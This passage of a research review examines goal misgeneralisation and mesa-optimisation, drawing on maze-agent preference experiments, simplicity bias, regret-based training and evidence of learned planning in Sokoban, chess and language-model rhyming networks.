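Each of these experiments tested only a few choices. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's training history predicts its choices among many unfamiliar objects. Their mazes were 8 × 8 grids in which about a fifth of the squares were walls. The agent saw an image of the maze and received +1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step. Each attempt lasted at most 200 steps.

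There were 12 possible goals, each with one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained separate copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red or black goals. They left blue goals out of this second stage because red and blue each occupy one channel of the image, so the results should be symmetrical. The main analysis used 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. Brown and Young also trained other agents, many with an unrewarded distractor object in the maze, for a total of 298.

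For the test, the researchers added one new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects in total, and put two different objects in each maze. They ran each agent for 100 episodes on each of the 276 possible pairs and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

### Testing whether preferences are coherent

Training without distractors never required a choice between objects, so the agents could have chosen erratically. Brown and Young tested whether a single score for each object could explain an agent's choices:

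P(A chosen over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Under this rule, the odds multiply. If an agent chooses a red cross over a blue ring three times as often as the reverse, and a blue ring over a black plus twice as often as the reverse, it should choose the red cross over the black plus six times as often, or about 86% of the time. An agent that usually chose each object over the next, and the last over the first, would break the rule.

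They split each agent's 276 pairs into four parts, estimated the scores from three parts and used the scores to predict the fourth. Across all agents, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure excludes pairs in which the two objects' shares differed by less than ten percentage points.

The choices were therefore mostly coherent, but the test is easier to pass than it may seem. On average, the agents did not pursue most objects, so many pairs probably contained one object that attracted the agent and another that it reached mainly by accident. A ranking can predict the choice in such pairs without capturing any fine comparison between goals.

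### What the agents preferred

Brown and Young measured the effect of a feature, such as redness, by averaging an agent's scores over all the objects that have it. Shape generally had a stronger effect than colour. For example, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. The walls were also black, so an agent that simply headed for black would have kept running into them.

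Early goals persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. This pattern held across the two-stage agents.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited how much it learned to value the new one. An agent trained to pursue red objects and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the two stages could therefore change the final preferences substantially. When the goals shared no feature, Brown and Young did not find a strong effect of order.

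### A model of how training shapes the preferences

Brown and Young then tried to predict the preferences from the training history alone, using a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers and simulates how training would change them. It works as follows:

1. Write each object as a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a one for red, a one for cross and zeros elsewhere.
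2. Give the object a value v = φ · Sw, where w is the list of ten hidden numbers and S is a table of weights, the same for all agents. S determines how readily each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another.
3. Turn values into choices. With objects a and b in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching a is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
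4. Simulate the first stage of training. Start every entry of w at the same value w₀ and take 100 small steps in the direction that most increases J = p + τh(p). Here p is the predicted probability of reaching the training goal, h(p) is a measure of uncertainty that is largest at p = ½, and τ limits how certain the simulated agent becomes.
5. For a second stage, continue from the final w with the new goal.
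6. Compare the predicted choices with the real ones, and adjust S, τ and w₀ to reduce the difference. These contain 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all the agents.

Without a distractor, the direction of each step in the simulation is

∇J = (1 − τv) σ(v) (1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ

The value v of the training goal stops changing when it reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, so v would settle at about 1.43, and a fully trained agent would reach a lone goal about 81% of the time. The order of the stages matters because each stage raises the goal's value only as far as this limit.

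Suppose the limit is 1.5, all values start at zero, and training on one feature does not affect the others. Suppose also that crosses gain value twice as fast as red or diamonds. Training on a red cross then gives 1.0 to crosses and 0.5 to red. If the agent instead trains on a red diamond first, red and diamonds each get 0.75. A red cross is then already worth 0.75, so training on it adds only 0.75: 0.5 to crosses and 0.25 to red. The final values are 1.0 for red, 0.75 for diamonds and 0.5 for crosses.

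In the reverse order, the first stage gives crosses a value of 1.0 and red a value of 0.5. Training on the red diamond then adds 0.5 each to red and diamonds, so the final values are 1.0 for red, 0.5 for diamonds and 1.0 for crosses. The simulated agent values crosses twice as much when it meets them first. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animal conditioning, where an animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone added later. If the two goals share no features, the order makes no difference in this example.

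### How well the model predicts

The table gives the average difference between the predicted and observed choices, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. For the last two columns, Brown and Young fitted the model to simple kinds of training and tested it on more complicated ones.

| Model | Fit to all agents | New training histories | Fit on one stage, tested on two | Fit without distractors, tested with them |
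|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Adds values for pairs of features | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No effects between features | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities for all outcomes | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

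The full model did best throughout. Even when the researchers fitted feature values directly to each agent's choices, which takes 2,980 numbers, the difference was 0.125. With 57 numbers and without using any individual agent's choices, the full model therefore achieved about 89% of the improvement over equal probabilities that is possible for models that add up feature values. It correctly predicted the more popular object in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% when the researchers excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

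The model that ignores order came very close, while the one that uses only the last stage did much worse. The content of the first training stage clearly mattered, but the order of the stages explained little of the overall variation. This is weaker path dependence than in the Markov-chain transformers. Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

### Two readings of coherent preferences

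The case for a mesa-optimiser starts from the separation between which objects the agents pursued and how they reached them. The agents could navigate new mazes to objects they had never seen, and their choices between objects fit a consistent ranking. A planner whose mesa-objective gives points for crosses and red things would behave this way.

But a heuristic policy can pass the same test. A network might respond to each object in the image with a certain strength and move towards the one with the strongest response. The strengths would act as scores, so the agent's choices would be coherent even though it never compared two routes. With only a fifth of the squares blocked, moving towards an object and stepping around walls should usually be enough to reach it. The network also had only four layers before its output, while two random squares on an empty 8 × 8 grid are more than five steps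 apart on average, so it had little room to work through a route step by step.

The latent model's success doesn't show whether the agents plan or follow heuristics either. It predicts their choices from a few feature weights shaped by training history, which fits the heuristic reading, but the same weights could make up a planner's mesa-objective. The model predicts which object an agent will reach but not how the network finds its way there, and Brown and Young did not look for search inside their networks.

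In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found 11 channels (groups of activations laid out like the image) that tracked the position of the cheese in a maze agent's network. Changing a single activation could steer the agent towards a different goal location, which shows that the network used an internal representation of where the cheese was. They describe the network as pursuing several goals, depending on the context. These results don't establish that the agent plans, because a heuristic policy would also need to represent the cheese's location, and the researchers changed that location rather than a score attached to a candidate route. Researchers have found evidence of planning in the Sokoban agent.

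Brown and Young also average their results over 100 random mazes, which hides a difference that could help distinguish a planner from a policy that responds to appearance and straight-line distance. The agent lost 0.1 reward for every extra step in training, so a planner that had learned this penalty should sometimes choose a less valued object nearby over a favourite at the end of a long detour. The detour should not affect the other policy's choice.

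### Is salience the same as simplicity?

Brown and Young call a feature salient if it has a strong effect. If salient features are those easiest for a network to learn, their results support the simplicity-bias explanation. Brown and Young themselves attribute the stronger effect of shape to a known bias of convolutional networks, the type of image network they used. The fitted table S cannot show which account is right, because its salience values were estimated from the same choices that salience is meant to explain.

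In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on pictures in which colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on pictures in which these cues disagreed. All three architectures they tested relied most on colour. As an independent measure of each cue's simplicity, the researchers looked for the smallest network that could learn it, and the resulting order matched how much the classifiers relied on each cue. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000.

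*Neural Redshift* (2024) went further by varying the strength of the simplicity bias. It compared networks that differed in how complex their functions were before training, and trained them on images that contained both a colour and a digit. Networks biased towards low complexity relied on colour, while those biased towards medium complexity learned the digit best. So the preference for colour in these classifiers depended at least partly on simplicity.

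Applied directly to the maze agents, this evidence predicts the wrong result, because shape affected them more than colour did. This is probably because the difficulty of a cue depends on how the experimenter draws it. In the fitted model, red and blue were more salient than diamonds but less salient than crosses, rings and pluses, so shape was not always more salient than colour. A fair test would measure how many examples or parameters a network needs to learn each feature in these mazes, before looking at any preferences. If crosses were no easier to learn than diamonds, simplicity would not explain why crosses had a much stronger effect.

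Another maze study shows that the words "colour" and "shape" can be misleading. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined the agent that preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The original program shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects to remove this difference, their first agent still preferred the gem.

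They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most went to the gem. When the line was green, many went to the line, while others still went to the gem. Images store red, green and blue in separate channels, and yellow is a mix of red and green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that each agent had learned to detect the yellow line mainly through one of these channels. To an agent that relies on the green channel, a green line looks like the training goal, so it seems to prefer shape. An agent that relies on the red channel barely detects the green line, so it goes to the yellow gem and seems to prefer colour.

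On a black background, the agents split about evenly between red and green lines. Simplicity bias doesn't predict which channel an individual agent will use if both are equally simple, and the random seed appears to have determined the choice. Some surprising preferences were rarer. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

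Given these results, it is a real limitation that Brown and Young used only one seed for each training history. The average effects are fairly reliable because there are many related histories, but some individual preferences could be due to the particular seed.

### Changing the goal by changing the levels

If the learned goal depends on which situations training leaves ambiguous, changing those situations should change the goal. The effect was large in early experiments. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last fifth of every level, and their agent then went to the coin wherever it was.

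In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how many such levels an agent needs. They call a level distinguishing if pursuing the wrong goal there can reduce the agent's reward. Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the reward on each level is at most 1. An agent that fails every distinguishing level but is perfect on the rest still averages within 0.01 of the best possible score, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best score may produce this agent. In general, if a share α of levels is distinguishing and training stops within ε of the best score, goal misgeneralisation remains possible whenever α ≤ ε.

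Their remedy uses regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. The minimax regret method trains the agent to do well on the levels where its regret is greatest. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on distinguishing levels, so an ideal version of the method keeps presenting them, even if they were rare at first. The researchers proved that an agent within ε of the best possible result by this standard is also within ε of the best score on any mixture of the available levels.

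They tested both methods on three maze tasks. When they drew training levels at random in fixed proportions, agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn to reach cheese that was usually in a corner. The agents needed about the same share in a task with keys and chests, but only about 1% when the cheese was usually on a dish. The regret-based methods all succeeded in the corner task with 1%, and some needed less. The most flexible one, which used the exact best possible score, was robust in all three tasks whenever training included any distinguishing levels.

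Practical regret-based methods have to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own attempts. In the keys task, agents rarely happened to do well on distinguishing levels, so the estimates were poor, and one method did worse than selecting levels at random. The methods also failed when they started with no distinguishing levels, unless they could edit existing levels into distinguishing ones.

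The compression account of simplicity bias plausibly explains the thresholds. If a simpler but wrong goal loses its advantage after 100 distinguishing levels, the agent needs 10,000 training levels when 1% are distinguishing and 1,000 when 10% are. Longer training should therefore lower the share of distinguishing levels needed, and it did make random selection slightly more robust in the dish task. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not measure the description length of either goal. Rewards on distinguishing levels would also correct a planner's mesa-objective, so the thresholds show that the training levels affect which goal an agent learns, but not whether the agent searches for ways to reach that goal.

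## Networks that plan: a Sokoban agent, with chess and verse for comparison

A maze agent that reaches a red cross may have planned its route or may just have closed the distance step by step, and its choices rarely show which. Researchers therefore look for signs of planning inside networks, and it helps to separate three things they can find:

- **Future information is present.** A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the network's activations, can read off what the network will do several steps later.
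- **The information is used.** A causal intervention that changes this information also changes the behaviour.
- **Alternatives are compared.** The network holds more than one possible plan, and some process inside it selects between them.

A heuristic policy can also contain and use information about its future actions, for example if a learned habit fixes the next five moves at once. A policy is searching only if it compares alternatives. The best evidence of such comparison comes from a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

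### A puzzle and a network with no built-in planner

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 grid, with walls around the edge.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 such levels by reinforcement learning. Its core has three convolutional layers. Each layer computes a new value for every square from the 3 × 3 patch around it, using the same small table of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board. The network runs the three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move. Nobody gave it a model of the game or a procedure for exploring moves.

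After a billion training steps, the Sokoban agent solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for the best of several rival networks that had planning built in. A deep image network without memory solved 96%.

Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to generalise to new layouts, learn from relatively little data and benefit from extra computing time. The network did well on new layouts and lost only 3.5% of its performance when the number of boxes rose from four to seven. But a good enough set of heuristics might also generalise well, so the effect of extra time is more informative.

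### Extra time to think

Researchers give the network more computation but no new information by showing it the opening position repeatedly and ignoring the moves it chooses. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and found that six of these "thinking steps" raised its solve rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard levels. Guez and colleagues had seen a similar gain on medium levels, but none in a simpler recurrent network whose memory was not laid out like the board.

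The extra thinking time seems to prevent hasty mistakes. The network could solve some levels only with six thinking steps. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the way for the other boxes. More thinking did not always help, and the benefit fell slightly beyond 16 steps.

The network also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. A probe showed that its plans were worse than usual when these cycles began and improved faster during them. Forcing the network to think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then took the same path as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the network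 with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, and standing still replaced many of the cycles. Most of the cycles therefore appear to give the network more time to plan, though some may be accidental.

These results rule out a policy that computes its response to a position in one fixed pass. They do not show that the network searches, because any process that settles gradually on an answer, such as gradient descent on a regression task, can benefit from more time. The benefit of extra time was also unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve the same level, so the network probably does not work like A*.

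### Reading a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them guide its actions. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes that received the network's activations did far better than probes that received only the board, so the network, rather than the probe, had done most of the computation needed to predict the moves. The probes' predictions also improved as the network had more time.

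To test whether the network used this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one. They altered the activations to mark the short route as one the agent would never take and to point the agent towards the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases when the routes were for the agent, and in 56% to 81% when they were for a box, depending on which layer the researchers altered. Random changes of similar size succeeded in at most 34% of cases. In the examples they examined, the probes showed a new plan along the long route, so the interventions had not simply forced individual moves.

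A network's activations can contain information that has little effect on its behaviour. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which box the agent would push next. It scored 74 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. But when they used the probe to change the activations, the agent's behaviour changed as intended in only 5.5% of cases. A probe for the direction in which boxes would move had an F1 score of 86, and using it to change the activations had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases.

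The ability to form plans and the benefit from extra time also developed together. Bush and colleagues tested versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training, and it began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well. This correlation makes it less likely that the two are unrelated, though it does not show that the plans caused the benefit.

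### How paths grow, fail and compete

Probes show what a network represents, but not how it arrives there. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the computation directly through the weights. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. They inspected all of these and found 20 that record future box movements in one direction, 10 that record the agent's own movements, and 29 that combine several directions. A high value in a "box right" channel, for example, means that the network intends to push a box right from that square. (In some channels the sign is reversed.)

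Some of these 59 channels, called path channels, cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover ten to fifty moves ahead. The network can therefore plan to push one box rightward across a square and later push another box downward across the same square. The remaining 37 channels mostly hold the next move or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

The network builds its plan in these channels as follows:

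1. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets mark the squares next to them. This starts paths that lead away from the boxes and others that lead into the targets.
2. Other kernels extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines, and weaker kernels add turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The extension kernels carry these back along the path and erase it.
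4. Where paths disagree about which way to push a box from a square, the channels for the different directions suppress each other until the strongest one wins.

A simplified formula for a "box right" channel along one row of the board shows why the same kernel can both extend and erase a path:

a′(x) = g(w · a(x − 1) + b(x))

Here a(x) is the channel's current value on square x, and a′(x) is its value after the next round of computation. The weight w belongs to the extension kernel, b(x) is the input from the board, and g limits the result to between −1 and 1. A positive value moves one square to the right each round, drawing a path. The kernel for the opposite direction uses a(x + 1) instead, so a negative value at a wall moves left and erases the path that led there. The real layers combine many such terms, some by multiplication.

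Taufeeque and colleagues followed the erasing process in a 20 × 20 level. A path growing backwards from a target reached a junction where it could continue straight or turn. It continued straight, because the kernels for straight lines are stronger, and ended at a wall. Negative values then spread back from the wall along the path and weakened it at the junction. A path grew in the other direction instead and eventually met the one coming from the box.

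When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network drew its plan straight through the wall. They tried the same intervention in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had collapsed beside a negative square. It prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions.

The competition between paths is the most direct evidence that the network compares alternatives. In one level, a box could reach its target by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes appeared in the channels at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

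### Ablating and steering the plan

To test how much the network relies on these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what they had stored from the previous step. This removed the channels' memory but didn't disable them completely, because the network could still recompute their values from the current position and its other channels. Ablating the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while ablating the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also ablated 37 path channels chosen at random, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

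The network clearly depends on carrying its paths from one step to the next. The other channels may also matter for acting, but some of them represent only the next move, which the network can recompute at every step, so erasing their memory should do little harm.

The steering experiments changed channel values at 10,000 moments in play to make the agent move in a different direction. The table shows how often this worked, along with the corresponding results for the 2024 probes.

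| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box movements, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent movements, using a probe | 20.7% |

The highest scores are the least informative about planning, because even a pure heuristic policy must represent its next move somewhere. The score for the box path channels is more informative, because these channels also represent moves many steps ahead. The agent's path channels probably scored lower because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. The box probe's 82.5% is higher than the 49.3% reported above because it counts a success if any of the alternative directions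 worked.

The researchers then examined four more networks trained from different random seeds. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extended paths in both directions. Most also had the same clear pattern of competition between directions. This comparison covered channels and weights, so the ablation figures describe only the original network.

### Levels far larger than those in training

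Changing the size of a puzzle should affect a search procedure less than it affects a collection of memorised patterns. In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues (2023) proposed using this difference to test maze-solving transformers, although they expected sophisticated search and crude heuristics to be hard to tell apart in practice.

The Sokoban network only partly passes this test. Its final block accepts only 10 × 10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that block with a simple readout of the next move, which let the convolutional core play on boards of other sizes. It solved 64 of 484 levels larger than the training levels in both dimensions. On corridors that zigzag across the board, it succeeded up to a size of 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 on, however long it had to compute.

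This failure happens because the values in the path channels fade as a path gets longer, and training never required very long paths. In the simplified formula, with an invented weight of w = 0.9, a signal that starts at 1 falls to 0.35 after ten squares and to 0.04 after thirty. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 raises it to 1.08, so the signal no longer fades.

Taufeeque and colleagues made the same kind of change to the kernels that update and maintain the network's stored values. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 version of the level with the misleading junction, which it had previously failed. Stronger kernels preserve good paths over longer distances and also make bad ones harder to erase. The main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but the appendix reports success at 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4, unable to abandon a bad path.

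This strongly supports their description of the mechanism, because the description predicted a repair that needed no further training. The result also shows that the network had learned a general procedure with constants tuned to small boards. Failure out of distribution is poor evidence that a network does not search, as with the regression transformers whose step size suited only one scale of inputs.

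### Is the network a mesa-optimiser?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network did not search. They could read its plan, but they had found no representation of each plan's value and no mechanism for choosing between plans. In the 2025 paper, after finding the competition between paths, they concluded that mesa-optimisers that act in an environment do exist. In the slides for a 2026 conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues also call the network a mesa-optimiser, but they describe its method of selecting plans as only "sort of a value function".

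The values in the path channels act as the objective. Targets contribute positive values and obstacles negative ones, and the kernels spread both along the paths. The value on a box's square therefore reflects how promising pushing the box in each direction is. This resembles a Q-function, which in reinforcement learning estimates the future reward from a given action in a given situation.

The resemblance is imperfect, because a Q-function for this game would subtract 0.1 for every step, while the path values do not depend on length. The researchers showed this by starting the network with two partly drawn paths from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When both needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer path, which reached the target with a higher value. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose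 the shorter. Normally the network starts with no paths drawn, so a short path connects first and is chosen.

The process can still count as search. Breadth-first search, a textbook method, extends every route one step at a time and accepts the first to reach the goal, so it finds a shortest path without comparing the lengths of complete paths. But it is harder to claim that the network explicitly represents an objective, as the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser requires. The preference for short routes comes from the order in which paths grow, and the preference for targets comes partly from the kernels that start paths there. Researchers have not found a separate component that takes a finished plan and returns a score.

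The 2025 paper names four components of a search algorithm. The network has a version of each, but these differ from the ones in A*.

| Component | A* search | The Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| States | A separate record of each position it considers | Planned moves for all boxes, marked on shared maps of the board |
| Effects of actions | The rules of the game | Kernels that move activity one square, with negative values at obstacles |
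| What to explore next | The position with the lowest cost so far plus estimated cost to the goal | Many paths at once, from both ends, preferring straight lines |
| Choice between plans | Total cost | The strongest activity on a square |

There is good evidence that the network searches for routes for pushing a box, but weaker evidence that it makes plans covering a whole level. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how it decides when to switch between boxes, and slightly changing an irrelevant obstacle can sometimes change which plan it chooses. Whether the network counts as a mesa-optimiser depends mainly on whether values spread through a plan can count as an explicit objective. If they can, it is a mesa-optimiser whose objective differs slightly from the one that training rewarded. On a stricter reading, it is a learned search process whose objective is built into how it searches.

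### Could a simplicity bias have produced the search?

The network learned a short rule, which is to extend paths from both ends, erase those that fail and keep the strongest. A simplicity bias could therefore have favoured it, as Hubinger and colleagues predict in their compression argument. None of these experiments measured the bias directly, but several results are relevant to this explanation.

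The architecture can represent a rule of this kind with few weights. A 3 × 3 kernel has nine weights for each pair of channels it connects, and they apply everywhere on the board. Separate weights for each of the 64 squares inside the walls would take 576 per pair. The network also reuses its layers, so the objection of NicholasKees and janus that a transformer has to learn the same search routine again in each layer doesn't apply to it.

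However, a network can play well without reusing layers. Guez and colleagues also trained a version with nine different layers, each used once per move. It learned more slowly at first but eventually solved 94% of medium levels, compared with 91.5% for the version with three layers used three times. The version with the shortest description, a single layer used nine times, did worse than both on ordinary levels, so the extra capacity helped.

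The trained network is also much less compact than the summary of its algorithm. It has 20 channels for box movements in just four directions, and most individual kernels deviate from the ideal pattern. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute part of this redundancy to speed. Activity can move only one square per convolution, so copies of a path channel in several layers let a path grow faster. This fits Vendrov's view that limits on computation matter more than the length of a program.

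The speed of learning is more favourable to the simplicity explanation. The competition between directions appeared within 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, and Marty and colleagues count a pattern as simple if a network learns it quickly. To use this as evidence, though, we would need to know how quickly the network could learn a heuristic policy that played equally well. The five networks were also similar, which suggests that the outcome did not depend much on the random start, as we would expect if training favoured a particular solution.

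Guez and colleagues found that the number of parameters is a poor guide to which solution training will produce. With only 10,000 training levels, the gap between performance on training levels and new levels was 6.5% for the full network and 33.5% for a version with about 300,000 fewer parameters. They concluded that a theory of generalisation should consider which algorithms a network can run, not just simple measures of its complexity. Perhaps the larger network had enough computation for a general procedure, while the smaller one had to rely more on patterns in its training levels.

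So simplicity bias may help explain why training produced this search process, but explaining what the network does still requires describing the search. The predictions that the network would choose the longer of two half-drawn paths, and that it would plan through a wall when researchers reversed the negative values there, came from understanding the mechanism. We could not have made them knowing only that the network had learned a simple fit to its training levels.

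### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. In 2024, researchers tested the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass, and found that it looked ahead. They used puzzles that a weaker network could not solve and replaced Leela's activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. In the middle layers, the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply was often among those that mattered most.

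They also found an attention head, one of the parallel units in a transformer's attention layers, that carried information from this future square to the square of the immediate move. Blocking that connection made the network less likely to choose the right move. The network therefore contained and used information about future moves, but these experiments followed only the single best line of play.

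*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the earlier look-ahead findings to the seventh move of a sequence, counting both players' moves, although the evidence was weak at that distance. In 609 puzzles chosen for having two about equally good lines of play, disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other.

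This suggests that the network compares the consequences of alternatives, but the effect is partly automatic because the probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so lowering one move's probability raises the others'. The result shows that both futures influence the choice, but it doesn't identify a process like the competition between path channels. Cruz acknowledges that he cannot tell whether the network plans or relies on sophisticated pattern matching.

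During training, Leela plays games against itself using tree search, and its network learns to predict how often the search will explore each move. The Sokoban agent learned only from rewards, so its planning is better evidence that search can emerge without examples to imitate.

Even when a network looks ahead successfully, it may not act on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final one. The researchers repeated the 2024 tests on 8,648 such puzzles. The network still looked ahead much as usual, and a probe could identify the player's next move after the opponent's reply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved.

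In 87.3% of these cases, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually preferred a quieter move. Its late layers gave more weight to safety, such as protecting its own king. When the researchers shifted the activations to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The change also made it fail some puzzles it had previously solved, so caution is often useful.

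The training objective did not cause these errors. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search on the same positions, the training targets it produced put 93.1% of the probability on the correct move, on average. The part of the network that estimates who will win also rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of cases. The network chose moves that conflicted with its own evaluation, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the states its critic rated most highly.

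The result matters for both explanations because a network can contain real look-ahead and still, in unusual positions, follow a general preference that was sensible in most training positions. In those unusual positions, the preference for safe moves would predict the network's behaviour better than the look-ahead would. As in Belrose and Pope's hospital example, finding a search process is not enough to predict what a system will do.

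### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a rhyme is easier to set up if the model has chosen the final word beforehand. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for such planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word or idea, and that representation must also shape the text leading up to that word or idea. For example, a representation that causes the model to write "accountant" should also cause it to write "an" instead of "a" beforehand. They found such representations in Qwen-3 models, and larger models planned more successfully.

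Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen describe an earlier finding about Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model used a representation of "rabbit" to build a second line that led naturally to that word. The larger Qwen-3 models produced valid rhymes more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but they seldom planned far ahead. A successful rhyme therefore doesn't show that a model had already chosen the rhyming word when it began the line.

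Probes have found future rhymes more widely. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break or at later positions, then tested them on another 200. In the Gemma-3 family, the advantage of the line break over the first word of the new line rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. Larger models thus seem to gather information about the rhyme before they start the line, though a probe alone cannot show that they use it.

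Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested whether models use a rhyme chosen in advance by adding a vector to the activations at the end of the first line. This changed both the final rhyme and the words leading up to it, even in models with one billion parameters. They call this kind of planning universal, which seems to conflict with the limited planning found in Qwen-3, but the methods differ. Inserting a rhyme can show that a model is able to use one in advance, but not how often the model selects one in advance by itself.

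Models of similar size also differ in where they store the rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature that responded to words rhyming with "night". It was active at the line break after the first line but not after the second, where no further rhyme was needed. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active at the line break, and steering the model there did not work.

The probes and the steering experiments show that information about a future word is present and can be used. But both could give the same results in a model that retrieves one suitable rhyme by association without evaluating others, much as the memorising transformers retrieved a stored Markov chain. To show search, researchers would have to find several candidate words in the model and a process that scores them, for example by how easily each could end a sensible line. Other work has found that language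 models retain information about correct continuations that they do not use, but a model can retain alternatives without comparing them.

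## Language models that misbehave broadly after narrow training

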